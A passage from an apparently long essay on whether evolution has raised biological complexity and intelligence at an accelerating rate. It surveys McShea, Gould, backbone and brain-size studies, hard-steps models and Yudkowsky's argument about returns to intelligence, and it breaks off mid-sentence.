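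McShea calls a trend "driven" if increases are more likely than decreases across most lineages. A "passive" trend has no such bias, and the maximum or average rises because lineages start near a lower limit and can spread only upward.

### Room on one side

Gould made the best-known case for a passive trend in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994). He calls the minimum complexity of a living thing the "left wall", and argues that chemistry and physics forced life to begin beside it. Occasionally a lineage became more complex than any before it, which extended the range of complexity. Many others became simpler, but only to levels that other organisms already occupied. Bacteria remained the most common organisms throughout.

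Gould points out that life stayed almost entirely single-celled for the first five-sixths of its history, which is surprising if complexity is a great advantage. The animals usually listed as the most complex of their time, from jellyfish and trilobites to dinosaurs and humans, are distant relatives rather than a line of descent. He also suspects that a simpler body is an advantage in as many ways of life as a more elaborate one, as it is for many parasites.

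The success of bacteria rules out a push strong enough to carry most lineages away from the wall of minimal complexity, but not a weak push or one that acts only on animals. The long delay before animals appeared is also ambiguous evidence because, as Gould concedes, a lack of oxygen could explain it.

### How fast chance can raise the maximum

Gould gives no rate for the rise, but we can estimate one by modeling it as a random walk. If we measure complexity in doublings above the minimum, an organism at 3 is eight times as complex as one at 0. In this model, each lineage is equally likely to move up or down by a tenth of a doubling every million years, but it can't go below 0. Because the steps partly cancel, a typical lineage is about 0.1·√t doublings from its starting point after t million years.

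The record holder gets much further. The chance that a given lineage has climbed beyond height h is roughly e^(−h²/(2s²t)), where s is the step size, here 0.1. Multiplying by the number of lineages, N, gives the expected number beyond h, and the record lies about where that number falls to one:

h ≈ s·√(2t·ln N)

If N is fixed, the record rises with the square root of time. If the lineages branch steadily at rate b, then N = e^(bt) and ln N = bt, so the formula becomes h ≈ s·√(2b)·t, and the record rises in proportion to time. Since h is measured in doublings, a linear rise in h is exponential growth in raw units.

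The table compares 1,024 lineages that never branch with one lineage whose descendants double in number every 50 million years. The multiples in brackets are in raw units.

| Million years | Record, 1,024 lineages throughout | Lineages with branching | Record with branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 doublings (13×) | 4 | 1.7 doublings (3×) |
| 250 | 5.9 doublings (59×) | 32 | 4.2 doublings (18×) |
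| 500 | 8.3 doublings (320×) | 1,024 | 8.3 doublings (320×) |
| 1,000 | 11.8 doublings (3,500×) | about 1 million | 16.7 doublings (100,000×) |

The formula is a rule of thumb and gives somewhat high values, especially when there are few lineages. The record's doubling time lengthens from about 54 million years in the first row to 170 million in the last without branching, but stays at 60 million with it. Neither case includes a bias toward complexity, and after a billion years half the lineages are still within about two doublings of the minimum.

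Small random changes would be enough to produce Sharov's straight line for functional DNA, which goes through about ten doublings in 3.4 billion years. If life branched steadily over that time into ten million species, a round number, the formula requires a typical lineage to drift up or down by only about 23 percent every hundred million years. An exponentially rising maximum is therefore not, by itself, evidence of selection for complexity, though this calculation doesn't prove that genomes grew by chance.

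Strict acceleration would require the lineages either to multiply at a growing percentage rate, rather than a steady one, or to take increasingly large steps.

### Tests that don't use the maximum

The maximum rises in both kinds of trend, so one of McShea's tests uses the minimum instead. If most lineages are becoming more complex, the minimum should eventually rise too, so a rising minimum suggests a driven trend. A constant minimum is inconclusive, because some lineages can stay simple when the push is weak. The test also assumes that the group is growing more diverse, since extinction can raise the minimum without any push by removing the simplest species.

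Another test looks at subgroups that began far from the lower limit of complexity. In a passive trend, most species in the whole group are near the limit, with a long tail above them, but a subgroup with room on both sides should spread evenly. If the subgroups also have long upper tails, something is probably pushing them toward greater complexity.

The most direct test compares descendants with their ancestors and counts increases and decreases in complexity. *Evolutionary Trends*, an introduction to the subject, explains that the comparison has to start from an ancestor of middling complexity, because the descendants of a very simple ancestor will probably be more complex in either kind of trend.

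McShea studied the backbone because it consists of repeated parts that he could measure. He considered a backbone more complex the more its vertebrae differed from one another. He took six measurements per vertebra in about 30 modern mammals and compared them with their ancestors, as Pobojewski reports in *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says*. The pairs of ancestors and descendants came from five groups (squirrels, ruminants, camels, whales and pangolins) and were about 30 million years apart, according to Discover's *Onward and Upward?* Most pairs showed no significant change in complexity, and among the rest, decreases were about as common as increases.

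George Boyajian and Tim Lutz found the same balance in ammonoids, extinct relatives of the nautilus whose shells preserve the wavy seams between their chambers. They measured how intricate the seams were in 615 genera, using one specimen from each. The most intricate seams belonged to later ammonoids, but descendants were as likely to have simpler seams than their ancestors as more intricate ones. Genera with intricate seams did not last longer, which counts against the idea that seams became more intricate because this helped the animals survive.

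The table gives McShea's summary of the evidence on causes in 1996, with the ammonoid comparison added.

| Feature | Maximum | Minimum | Descendants against ancestors | Suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell types in animals | Rose | Constant | Not compared | Either kind |
| Limb types in aquatic arthropods | Rose, then levelled off | Rose for a time | Not compared | Driven |
| Vertebrate backbone | Rose | Roughly constant | No bias | Passive |
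| Ammonoid seams | Rose, then levelled off | Rose slightly | No bias | Passive |

McShea drew no general conclusion from this and called his position "an emphatic agnosticism". The sample was small, and in most cases researchers could see before measuring that complexity had risen, which may have influenced their choice of group. Nobody had tested their assumption that a backbone or a row of limbs is representative of the whole animal. His caution seems right for animals in general, but the results for backbones and ammonoids do count against a steady upward push.

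### Steps in the mammalian backbone

McShea's comparisons started with animals that were already mammals, so they could not show how mammals' varied backbones first evolved. To investigate this, Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce measured the vertebrae of 15 extinct relatives of mammals and 35 living mammals for their 2019 paper, *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*. They scored how much the vertebrae in each backbone differed from one another and how far they formed distinct regions, then fitted seven models of how the scores had evolved.

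The two lowest-ranked models were a random walk and a random walk with a steady upward trend. Most of the others assumed that lineages move toward a best value and then stay near it. In the top-ranked model, which received 89 percent of the statistical weight for complexity, the best value changed twice, first in the cynodonts, the group from which mammals descend, and again in a large branch of placental mammals that includes primates, rodents and whales. The change in the cynodonts was the larger. Since cynodonts also show signs of a faster metabolism, such as a muscular diaphragm, Jones and colleagues suggest that a more active life favoured a more specialised spine.

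The result is good evidence against a uniform push, but weaker evidence for those two steps. Jones and colleagues placed them where earlier work had already found backbones becoming more varied, which gave the winning model an advantage. Their random walk also had no lower limit, so its poor fit does not rule out Gould's version, in which such a limit explains much of the rise in complexity.

The finding also does not contradict McShea's. A trend can be driven at one scale and passive at another, as a diagram in *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates. Selection could have moved the backbone to a new level of complexity when cynodonts arose, and their descendants could then have varied around that level in both directions.

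*Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (Li, Brinkworth and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger sample, 1,136 living species, and a cruder measure based on the number of vertebrae in each region of the spine. A spine scored higher the more evenly its vertebrae were divided among the regions. The southern long-nosed armadillo, with 7 neck, 9 chest and 5 lower-back vertebrae, scores 0.97 for evenness. Hoffmann's two-toed sloth has eleven more vertebrae but scores only 0.69, because they are split 6, 23 and 3.

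Li and colleagues used an evolutionary tree to estimate the scores of ancestral species. Increases significantly outnumbered decreases and were larger on average. Ancestors with high scores tended to have descendants with bigger gains, although the correlation was weak. This correlation is the closest result in these studies to Kurzweil's feedback.

Li and colleagues' test of subgroups gave more mixed results. They used a method from Wang (2001), *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, which divides a trend into passive and driven portions. Only 25 to 32 percent of the skew in the scores came from skew within the subgroups, which indicates driven change. They conclude that passive processes were mainly responsible for the trend, with some driven change.

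The excess of increases is hard to reconcile with the even balance McShea found. The results may differ partly because McShea compared the shapes of vertebrae, while Li and colleagues compared only their numbers. The newer study also used living species to estimate what their ancestors were like, and such estimates are least reliable when there is a trend. Until someone repeats the count with fossils, McShea's result deserves more weight, although his sample was far smaller.

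### Parts that drift apart

McShea himself has since argued that complexity inherently tends to increase. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed the zero-force evolutionary law, which holds that wherever there is variation and heredity, parts tend to become more different from one another unless selection or a constraint prevents it. On Duke University's page *Complexity*, McShea compares this to a new picket fence. One picket loses a chip of paint, a passing animal dents another, and after some years no two are alike. In the same way, the segments of a worm should diverge as each accumulates its own random heritable changes. A mammal has billions of cells but only about 250 cell types, and McShea thinks selection keeps the number of types so low.

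Complexity here means only that the parts differ. By this standard, a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. McShea agrees that only selection can make an eye that sees. The law describes a tendency that opposing forces may cancel. If increases and decreases balanced over the whole history of life, he would conclude that something had blocked the tendency.

That makes the law hard to test, though not impossible. According to the blog post *Origins of Biological Complexity*, Leonore Fleming and McShea examined the part types, shapes and colours of fruit flies and argue that complexity increases even without evolutionary pressure. *A Quantitative Formulation Of Biology's First Law* (McShea, Wang and Brandon, 2019) derives equations from random walks to separate the part of a trend due to the law from the part due to selection and constraint.

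*Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law* (Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues, 2012) objects that chance often reduces variation. Suppose a population has equal numbers of two versions of a gene, neither version has an advantage, and no mutations occur. Chance will eventually eliminate one version, so variation falls from its maximum to zero. McShea and Brandon reply that a lack of mutation is a constraint, so the law does not apply. But they also count mutation as a force, so one or the other is always present, and a law about what happens without forces or constraints could never apply.

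Whether things grow more different also depends on how different they are at the start. Barrett and colleagues imagine two populations with average heights of 3 feet 1 inch and 6 feet 11 inches. If selection pushes each toward a height picked at random between 3 and 7 feet, they will almost certainly become more alike. The picket fence behaves as McShea says because its pickets start out identical and can only become less alike. In this respect, the law resembles Gould's argument, with uniformity in place of the wall.

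The philosopher Mohan Matthen, in a review of *Biology's First Law*, accepts that random change always operates but notes that nobody knows how strong the tendency toward complexity is. Its strength matters more here than the logical puzzle. A strong tendency would make the rise in complexity a driven trend, while selection could overwhelm a weak one, as it may have done in McShea's backbones. Even a strong tendency would not speed up by itself. If each picket changes by independent random amounts, the typical difference between two pickets grows only with the square root of time.

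### The arrow of complexity

The "arrow of complexity" hypothesis is that the functional complexity of the most complex products of open-ended evolution tends to increase. Because it concerns organisms that work, it comes closer to what Kurzweil means by order. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, points out that the hypothesis is about maximum complexity, and that Gould accepted it, although other writers have listed him as an opponent. But Gould denied that evolution has a general bias toward complexity.

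Several theories imply that evolution is biased toward complexity. One is the arms race, in which each improvement in a predator or parasite calls for an improvement in its victim. According to another, borrowed from control engineering, organisms that can respond in more ways can survive in more situations. Miconi objects that neither theory accounts for how well simplicity can work. When programmers set evolving programs against each other, simple programs often beat complex ones by exploiting a single weakness. Beetles are simpler than chimpanzees, yet they could survive in almost any situation that a chimpanzee could.

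Selection has favoured complexity in particular cases. Cells that burn glucose with oxygen get up to 36 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, from each molecule of glucose, while fermentation yields two. Burning glucose with oxygen is the more complicated process, and it is now extremely widespread. But selection has also favoured simplicity. Dust mites have lost their stomachs. One lineage of tumour cells now passes from dog to dog by contact, so a single-celled parasite has descended from a mammal. Miconi judges that the overall trend has been passive.

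Even a passive trend toward complexity needs selection. Assembling parts at random would practically never produce an eye. Selection preserves designs that work, and small changes to a complex working design are far more likely to produce another complex working design than starting from scratch. The trend counts as passive because selection favors more complexity in some lineages and less in others.

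Miconi gives three conditions for a sustained rise in maximum complexity. First, arbitrarily complex working designs must be possible. Second, nothing in the process may impose a ceiling. Third, at the current maximum, steps to successful designs of equal or greater complexity must outnumber steps to designs that would make the existing ones fail. A new parasite or a very efficient simple competitor could reverse that balance at any time. Evolving computer programs have not sustained anything like the rise seen in nature. Miconi's account includes a feedback of the kind Kurzweil describes, since existing designs serve as stepping stones to more complex ones. But the account doesn't specify how fast complexity rises, and the feedback lasts only as long as those existing designs survive.

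### Forecasts from a rising maximum

If the trend is mostly passive, extending the curve of maximum complexity predicts only how far the maximum will rise as species come to vary more widely in complexity. It gives no reason to expect that today's most complex species will have more complex descendants. Their lineages are as likely to lose complexity as to gain it, because they are far from the lower limit, and the next species to exceed the current maximum may come from an unrelated lineage.

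The forecast also depends on how fast lineages multiply, which the curve does not show. If branching in the table's example stopped after 500 million years, at 1,024 lineages, the record's doubling time would jump from 60 to about 120 million years and keep lengthening, even though each lineage was changing as before. A real upper limit would eventually stop the rise, and the levelling off in arthropod limbs may reflect such a limit.

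If complexity rises in steps, as Jones and colleagues found, a smooth curve doesn't help predict when the next step will come. A forecaster would have to know what caused the earlier steps, such as a change in metabolism, and whether anything similar is likely to happen again.

Undirected branching can produce the same exponential as Kurzweil's feedback, so evidence for feedback has to come from within lineages. It has to show that lineages that had already gained complexity later gained more than the others, or gained it faster. So far, that evidence consists of a weak correlation in the vertebral counts of living mammals.

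## Whether intelligence has evolved at a growing rate

The evidence for growth within lineages is stronger for brains than for backbones. Brain size increased on most branches of the primate family tree, and the growth probably sped up among human ancestors. It is much less clear what this shows about intelligence, because intelligence leaves no fossils and researchers have to measure substitutes that each track it only loosely.

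### Brain size, neurons and behaviour

Palaeontologists estimate the volume of an extinct animal's brain from an endocast, a cast of the inside of its skull. Volume alone mostly reflects body size, which is why elephants and whales have the largest brains of any living animals. Harry Jerison, a pioneer in the study of fossil brains, therefore compared each brain with the size expected for the animal's body. The ratio is called the encephalization quotient, or EQ:

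EQ = E / (0.12 × P^(2/3))

Here E is the mass of the brain and P the mass of the body, both in grams. The formula predicts a brain of about 25 grams for a 3-kilogram cat. Cats have brains of about that size, so their EQ is close to 1.

The table below gives the share of the brain's surface taken up by the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's forebrain. The values come from *Digitized endocasts and brains* (Jerison, Early and colleagues, 2025), which measured 129 fossil specimens and 43 living ones.

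| Animal | Age (million years) | Brain (ml) | Body (kg) | Neocortex | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arctocyon*, an early mammal | 58 | 7 | 16 | 22% | 0.09 |
| *Hyracotherium*, an early relative of horses | 53 | 24 | 11 | 22% | 0.41 |
| *Hesperocyon*, an early dog | 32 | 19 | 3 | 52% | 0.75 |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 3.5 | 440 | 40 | 81% | 3.13 |
| Cat | living | 25 | 3 | 59% | 1.02 |
| Draft horse | living | 881 | 800 | 50% | 0.85 |
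| Zebra | living | 625 | 300 | 58% | 1.16 |
| Chimpanzee | living | 371 | 50 | 71% | 2.28 |
| Human | living | 1,370 | 70 | 78% | 6.72 |

The draft horse has a lower encephalization quotient (EQ) than the zebra despite its larger brain, because breeders gave it a much heavier body. Endocasts, which are casts of the skull cavity, can also mislead. In the same data, a koala has an EQ of 0.29 when measured from a cast of a brain and 0.66 from an endocast.

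The formula has a deeper fault in assuming that brain size plotted against body size forms a straight line on logarithmic scales. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, tested this on 1,504 data points and found a curve that flattens as bodies get larger. In the largest mammals, brain size changes about 44 percent less per unit of body mass than in the smallest. A straight line therefore overestimates the expected brain size of a very large animal, making it seem less intelligent than it is.

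Some neuroscientists prefer to count neurons, especially in the forebrain. Nobody can count them in a fossil, so estimates for extinct animals depend on guesses about neuron density. Even in living animals, Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, consider the counts noisy predictors of cognition. Body mass explains about 80 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals and about 90 percent among primates. Humans and ravens have roughly the number expected for animals of their kind and weight. Within species the evidence is mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains did better on some tests, but laboratory mice with more neurons did not.

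Behaviour is the most direct evidence of intelligence, but almost all of it comes from living animals, and it often contradicts the anatomical evidence. Caspar and colleagues cite experiments in which small-brained fish matched large-brained mammals and birds at several tasks. But brain size is the only one of these measures with a long fossil record, so claims about how fast intelligence evolved mostly depend on it.

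### Mammal brains over 60 million years

Jerison and colleagues found that the neocortex covered 15 to 20 percent of the average mammal brain 60 million years ago and covers 50 to 58 percent today, though the figures vary slightly within their paper. In an earlier study, Jerison estimated the increase at about 5 percentage points every 10 million years.

A steady gain in percentage points is slower than exponential growth. Going from 20 to 25 percent is an increase of a quarter, while going from 45 to 50 percent is only a ninth. The neocortex's share also stops rising at about 80 percent once EQ reaches 2, although brains keep getting larger. Today's average is probably too high, since 19 of the 43 living specimens are primates. Jerison died while the paper was under review, and the co-authors kept Jerison's older statistical methods, which don't account for how closely the species are related.

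In the early 1980s the palaeontologist Dale Russell extended the trend to animals in general, arguing that the highest relative brain size had grown exponentially. He speculated that *Troodon*, a small dinosaur with a large brain for its body, might have had humanlike descendants if its line had survived. But undirected branching could produce the exponential rise by itself.

Venditti and colleagues tested whether relative brain size tends to increase within lineages. Using a family tree of mammals, they estimated how fast it had changed on each branch, then added up the change along the path to each living species. If brains were as likely to shrink as to grow, species with more total change would not have larger brains on average. Across all mammals, species with more change did have larger brains, which seemed to confirm the old idea that mammal brains tend to grow. When they examined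 each order separately, however, they found the trend only in primates, carnivores and rodents. The other mammals showed no trend even when taken together.

The trend was strongest in primates. Brain mass increased on more than 80 percent of their branches and body mass on fewer than 65 percent, so shrinking bodies cannot explain why brains grew relative to body size. By McShea's definition this is a driven trend, and it lasted more than 55 million years. The ancestral sizes are model estimates, but increases far outnumber decreases. The analysis does not show whether the doubling time shortened over that time.

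A fast rate of change also does not necessarily mean a rise in intelligence. Relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals on the branch leading to humans, 21 times as fast on the branch leading to Temminck's mouse, a small African rodent, and 16 times as fast in the ancestors of living elephants.

Genes show no sign of acceleration either. Vinogradov and Anatskaya (2021), in *Growth of Biological Complexity from Prokaryotes to Hominids*, sorted human genes by the age of the group in which they first appeared. They found that, with smell genes excluded, gene families related to the nervous system stopped expanding after the first bony vertebrates, more than 400 million years ago. Mammals evolved much larger brains without a comparable burst of new nervous-system genes, presumably by using existing ones differently.

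### Growth among human ancestors

The best case for acceleration comes from the hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The earliest hominins, some seven million years ago, had brains of about 350 millilitres, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. *Australopithecus* had about 450 millilitres three million years ago (*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*), and *Homo sapiens* averaged 1,499 millilitres at its peak in the late Stone Age. These figures imply a doubling time of about 11 million years up to *Australopithecus* and 1.7 million years from then to the peak. This is acceleration in the strict sense, although the earliest value depends on very few skulls.

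It is harder to say whether growth kept accelerating after that. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies covering 233 specimens from the last 3.2 million years. The logarithm of brain volume rose by 0.416 per million years on average, which again gives a doubling time of 1.7 million years. But brain size hardly changed until 2 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, stayed level until about 700,000 years ago, and then rose again.

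The second of these bursts does not look faster than the first. Brains averaged 609 millilitres in *Homo habilis*, 969 in *Homo erectus* and 1,478 in *Homo sapiens*, according to figures compiled in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019). If these averages stand for the beginning and end of each burst, the doubling time was about 0.75 million years in the first and 1.1 million in the second. This calculation is crude because *Homo erectus* lasted a long time and its brain size varied.

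In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) used 285 skulls to separate change within each species from differences between species, taking body mass into account. Brains grew over time within species, and they grew faster in later ones. The slope of brain size over time was shallow in *Australopithecus africanus*, steeper in *Homo sapiens* and steepest in Neanderthals. Because the slopes are on a logarithmic scale, a steeper slope means a shorter doubling time. Miller and colleagues had also found accelerating growth, using species averages.

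Püschel and colleagues consider their result consistent with a feedback in which larger brains supported richer culture, language or social life, which in turn favoured larger brains. This would be Kurzweil's kind of feedback, but they did not test for it. They had no body mass for 184 of the 285 skulls and filled the gaps with random draws from plausible values. Repeating the analysis a thousand times, and again under many other assumptions, gave much the same result. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues against such a feedback as the cause, because the long periods without growth would not be expected if social or other processes within species had been driving it.

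I put more weight on Püschel and colleagues' result because they separated two kinds of change that Gingerich's curve mixes together. Even so, the acceleration covers a few species in one small branch of the primates, and not every hominin shows it. *Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall and lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 millilitres but made sophisticated tools.

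More recently, human brains seem to have shrunk. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decrease at about 10 percent, or 100 to 150 millilitres, over the last 10,000 years. At Gingerich's average rate, brains had taken about 250,000 years to grow by that amount. Bodies also became smaller, but *Shrunken Social Brains* reports that brains shrank more than this would explain. People invented farming, writing and science during the same period, so either brain size is a poor guide to what people can do or something else more than made up for the loss.

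### High intelligence in other branches

Complex behaviour has appeared in animals whose common ancestors had simple brains, so the rise of intelligence in primates is less likely to be a fluke. Crows and octopuses, for example, use tools. The last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was probably a tiny worm. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* dates marked increases in relative brain size and complexity to about 20 million years ago in parrots, crows and whales, and to more than 400 million years ago in cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses.

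These repeated origins show that evolution can reach a fairly high level of intelligence by several routes, but not that it usually does or that one gain leads to the next. Cephalopods appeared hundreds of millions of years before apes and never developed anything like human technology. *Kawingasaurus*, a distant relative of mammals, had an enlarged forebrain more than 250 million years ago, but its line died out.

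Many lineages show no rise in intelligence. Warm-blooded animals need a lot of food, and some researchers have proposed that finding it favoured larger brains. Caspar and colleagues checked this against fossils and found a marked increase in brain size in only three major warm-blooded groups, which were the dinosaur group that includes birds, the early mammals and their close relatives, and probably the pterosaurs (flying reptiles). Ceratosaurs, a group of meat-eating dinosaurs, were probably warm-blooded for about 150 million years and still had small brains at the end. One of the last, *Majungasaurus*, had a brain organised much like a crocodile's. The long success of animals like these without larger brains is strong evidence against a general pressure toward intelligence.

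The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that the chance of evolving human intelligence must be tiny, because only one of the roughly 50 billion species that have lived on Earth did so. Carl Sagan answered that many unlikely paths could together make intelligence likely. Mayr's argument also treats species as independent trials, but they share most of their history, and the first to develop technology may prevent the others from doing so.

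### Yudkowsky's inference from hominin brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that human evolution does not show each equal gain in intelligence needing ten times as much work as the one before. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If returns did fall that steeply, a machine that improved its own design would soon stall.

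The inference needs four premises:

1. The time a step took is a fair measure of how much natural selection went into it.
2. The later step did not take much longer than the earlier one.
3. The later step brought a comparable gain in intelligence.
4. Improvements that were easy or hard for natural selection are similarly easy or hard for engineers.

The dates support Yudkowsky. *Australopithecus* appeared about four million years ago, *Homo erectus* about two million and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, so each step took about two million years or slightly less. Brain volume roughly doubled in the first step and grew by half in the second, so growth slowed modestly, by far less than a factor of ten.

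Time is a weaker measure of selection. Püschel and colleagues interpret the differing slopes as differing strengths of selection for larger brains. If selection was stronger in later species, two million years would have included more total selection than before, which could hide a fall in the returns to selection. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" and says that a fuller treatment, based on cumulative selection, reaches roughly the same conclusion.

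The weakest premise is that the later step brought a comparable gain in intelligence. *Homo sapiens* looks so far ahead of *Homo erectus* mostly because of what people have achieved, and culture may explain those achievements better than brain design does. The earliest members of our species had brains much like ours but no farms, writing or science. Those came within the last 10,000 years or so, as brains shrank. If the achievements came mostly from knowledge built up over generations, the hominin record provides little evidence of how much a better brain helps.

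Yudkowsky can reply that culture required a better brain. A chimpanzee raised among people does not learn engineering, so some difference in brains matters a great deal. But crossing a threshold for culture could produce an enormous change once, and the next improvement might not be worth as much. I think the record counts against a tenfold fall in returns over this range of brain sizes, but the comparison covers only two steps in one lineage and cannot establish what would happen beyond the human range. Yudkowsky also points out that people could not use the gains from farming or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms.

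Engineers can copy, measure and redesign things that natural selection can only alter by small inherited changes. That might make their work easier, but it also means that the time evolution took is an uncertain guide to how long engineers will need.

### Looking back from a lineage that succeeded

Yudkowsky's paper also discusses another reason for caution, which researchers call an observer selection effect. Only creatures with something like human intelligence can ask how intelligence evolved, so they will always find that their own ancestors evolved it, whether that was almost certain to happen or happened on one planet in a trillion.

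In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used the effect to explain why humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's main lifetime of about 10 billion years. Brains evolve and stars burn through very different processes, so there is no obvious reason for the two to take similar amounts of time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should probably have appeared much earlier. Carter thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer than a star's lifetime to evolve. Most planets would then never produce it, and the few that did would have to produce it within their star's lifetime.

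Carter proposed that the delay came from a few "hard steps", each of which is necessary for intelligence but typically takes longer than the planet remains habitable. If there are n steps in sequence and each has an average waiting time β, the chance of completing them all by time t is about

(t/β)^n / n!

as long as t is much smaller than β. With four steps, doubling the time available makes success 16 times as likely, so success tends to come late.

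On the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, their dates are spread like n points placed at random along the habitable period. On average they divide it into n + 1 equal parts, the last of which is the time remaining after intelligence appears. The spacing is the same whether a typical step takes a hundred billion years or a hundred trillion, so observers cannot tell from the dates how improbable the steps were.

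The formula can be used to estimate the number of hard steps. Carter assumed that about half the habitable period remained, which suggests one or two steps. Later climate models indicated that complex life on Earth has only about another billion years, because the Sun is getting brighter. If the habitable period lasts 5.2 billion years in total, about a fifth of it remains, which suggests four steps. Other estimates go up to twelve.

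Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, checked the spacing of five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Major steps spaced this regularly would not be speeding up.

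The candidate steps are spaced more evenly than the model predicts, so they fit it less well than they seem to. The model places steps at random, which makes the gaps equal only on average. With five steps, the gaps should typically differ from the mean by about 0.7 billion years, but their standard deviation here is 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Researchers also already knew the dates when they chose these steps, and could have chosen others.

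### Rare luck or a slow planet

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used the dates of evolutionary transitions to estimate the average waiting time for up to four steps: the origin of life, eukaryotic cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They started without assuming that the steps were hard, giving equal weight to every power of ten from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10 billion billion years. They then updated on the dates, correcting for the fact that observers exist only where every step succeeded.

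For three steps (life, eukaryotes and intelligence), the starting assumptions gave a 27 percent probability to waiting times short enough for intelligence to evolve on more than 1 percent of Earth-like planets. Updating on the dates of these steps lowered that probability to 0.2 percent. Very short waits do not fit the record, because the steps took hundreds of millions of years or more. Very long waits fit as well as moderately long ones, because observers would see similar dates in either case.

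The result therefore depends heavily on the longest wait that the starting assumptions allow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have had to cap each average wait at about 6 billion years to get even odds that intelligence had more than a 10 percent chance of evolving. They consider a cap that low unreasonable because so little is known about the origin of life. But this is a judgement about chemistry and biology that cannot be derived from the dates.

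The treatment of observers is also open to dispute. Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, under which our existence is evidence that observers are common, so we should favour theories in proportion to the number of observers they predict. This assumption would reverse the result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set it aside partly because it would favour almost any theory, however bizarre, that predicted enough observers.

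Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. In their alternative, the steps were fairly likely once conditions allowed them, but those conditions took a long time to develop. The main example is oxygen, which was too scarce on the early Earth for humans and probably for any animals. Evolution would then look slow for billions of years and fast afterwards, even if its ability to produce new forms had not changed.

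They also explain why a likely step might appear to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. The single-celled organism *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants, but only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know they had existed. The first lineage to take a step may also stop others from following, by occupying the available niche or changing the environment. Humans may have done this to Neanderthals, whose intelligence was probably close to ours.

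Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of the oxygen argument. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared 340 million years ago. Short waiting times became more plausible, but more than 60 percent of the probability remained on waits so long that intelligence would have less than one chance in a trillion of evolving. This does not refute Mills and colleagues, because very long waits remain probable unless something other than the dates rules them out.

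Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Finding a second, independent origin of life or of complex cells would be better evidence against it than any further analysis of the dates. Multicellular life has already evolved independently more than 40 times, so it cannot be extraordinarily improbable.

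## Whether evolution speeds itself up

Biologists cannot tell from the dates of life's major steps whether one step made the next come sooner. To test the feedback Kurzweil proposed, they need mechanisms they can describe and organisms whose evolution they can watch. They have found plausible mechanisms, but in the longest experiments improvement has mostly slowed.

### How one step could help the next

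Sharov and Gordon describe three feedbacks that could make large genomes grow faster than small ones. The simplest is gene duplication, in which a copying error leaves a cell with a spare copy of a gene. The original still works, so mutations can alter the spare without harming the cell, and occasionally the altered gene does something new and useful. A genome with 4,000 genes has more genes that can be duplicated than one with 400, so it should gain new genes faster.

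Genes can also help one another to persist. A mutation that improves DNA proofreading makes the copying of every gene more accurate, including genes that evolve later. Errors are then less likely to ruin a new gene before selection can favour it.

Larger genomes also support more kinds of cells and tissues, and each kind is a new place for a gene to be useful. A gene that once did the same job throughout the body can split into versions suited to muscle, gut or nerve. Cell types can duplicate and diverge in much the same way.

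A similar feedback may operate between species. Yaeger (2009) traces the idea to the biologist Conrad Waddington and the economist Brian Arthur, who suggested that growing diversity makes niches more complex, and that more complex organisms then fill them. For example, a tree feeds insects, the insects feed birds, and the birds carry parasites that could not have existed before birds did.

Some inventions change how evolution searches for new designs. If two useful mutations arise in different members of an asexual population, their descendants compete and usually only one mutation survives. Sexual reproduction can combine both in one offspring. Embryonic development lets one mutation alter many parts together, for instance by lengthening all the limbs in proportion. Learning lets an animal cope with a new situation within its lifetime, which gives selection time to favour inherited changes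 that suit it. Wagner (2022) suggests that evolution may have helped to create the conditions for its own success, but adds that there was still little experimental evidence of selection for the ability to evolve.

None of these mechanisms implies a particular speed. Sharov and Gordon write that their three mechanisms may be enough for exponential growth, but they do not measure how much each contributes. Other forces slow growth. A larger genome has more places where a mutation can do harm, and Sharov and Gordon suggest that poor proofreading held back the genomes of bacteria and archaea.

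### How strong the feedback has to be

The equation that Sandberg discusses for the growth of knowledge works equally well for genes or functions:

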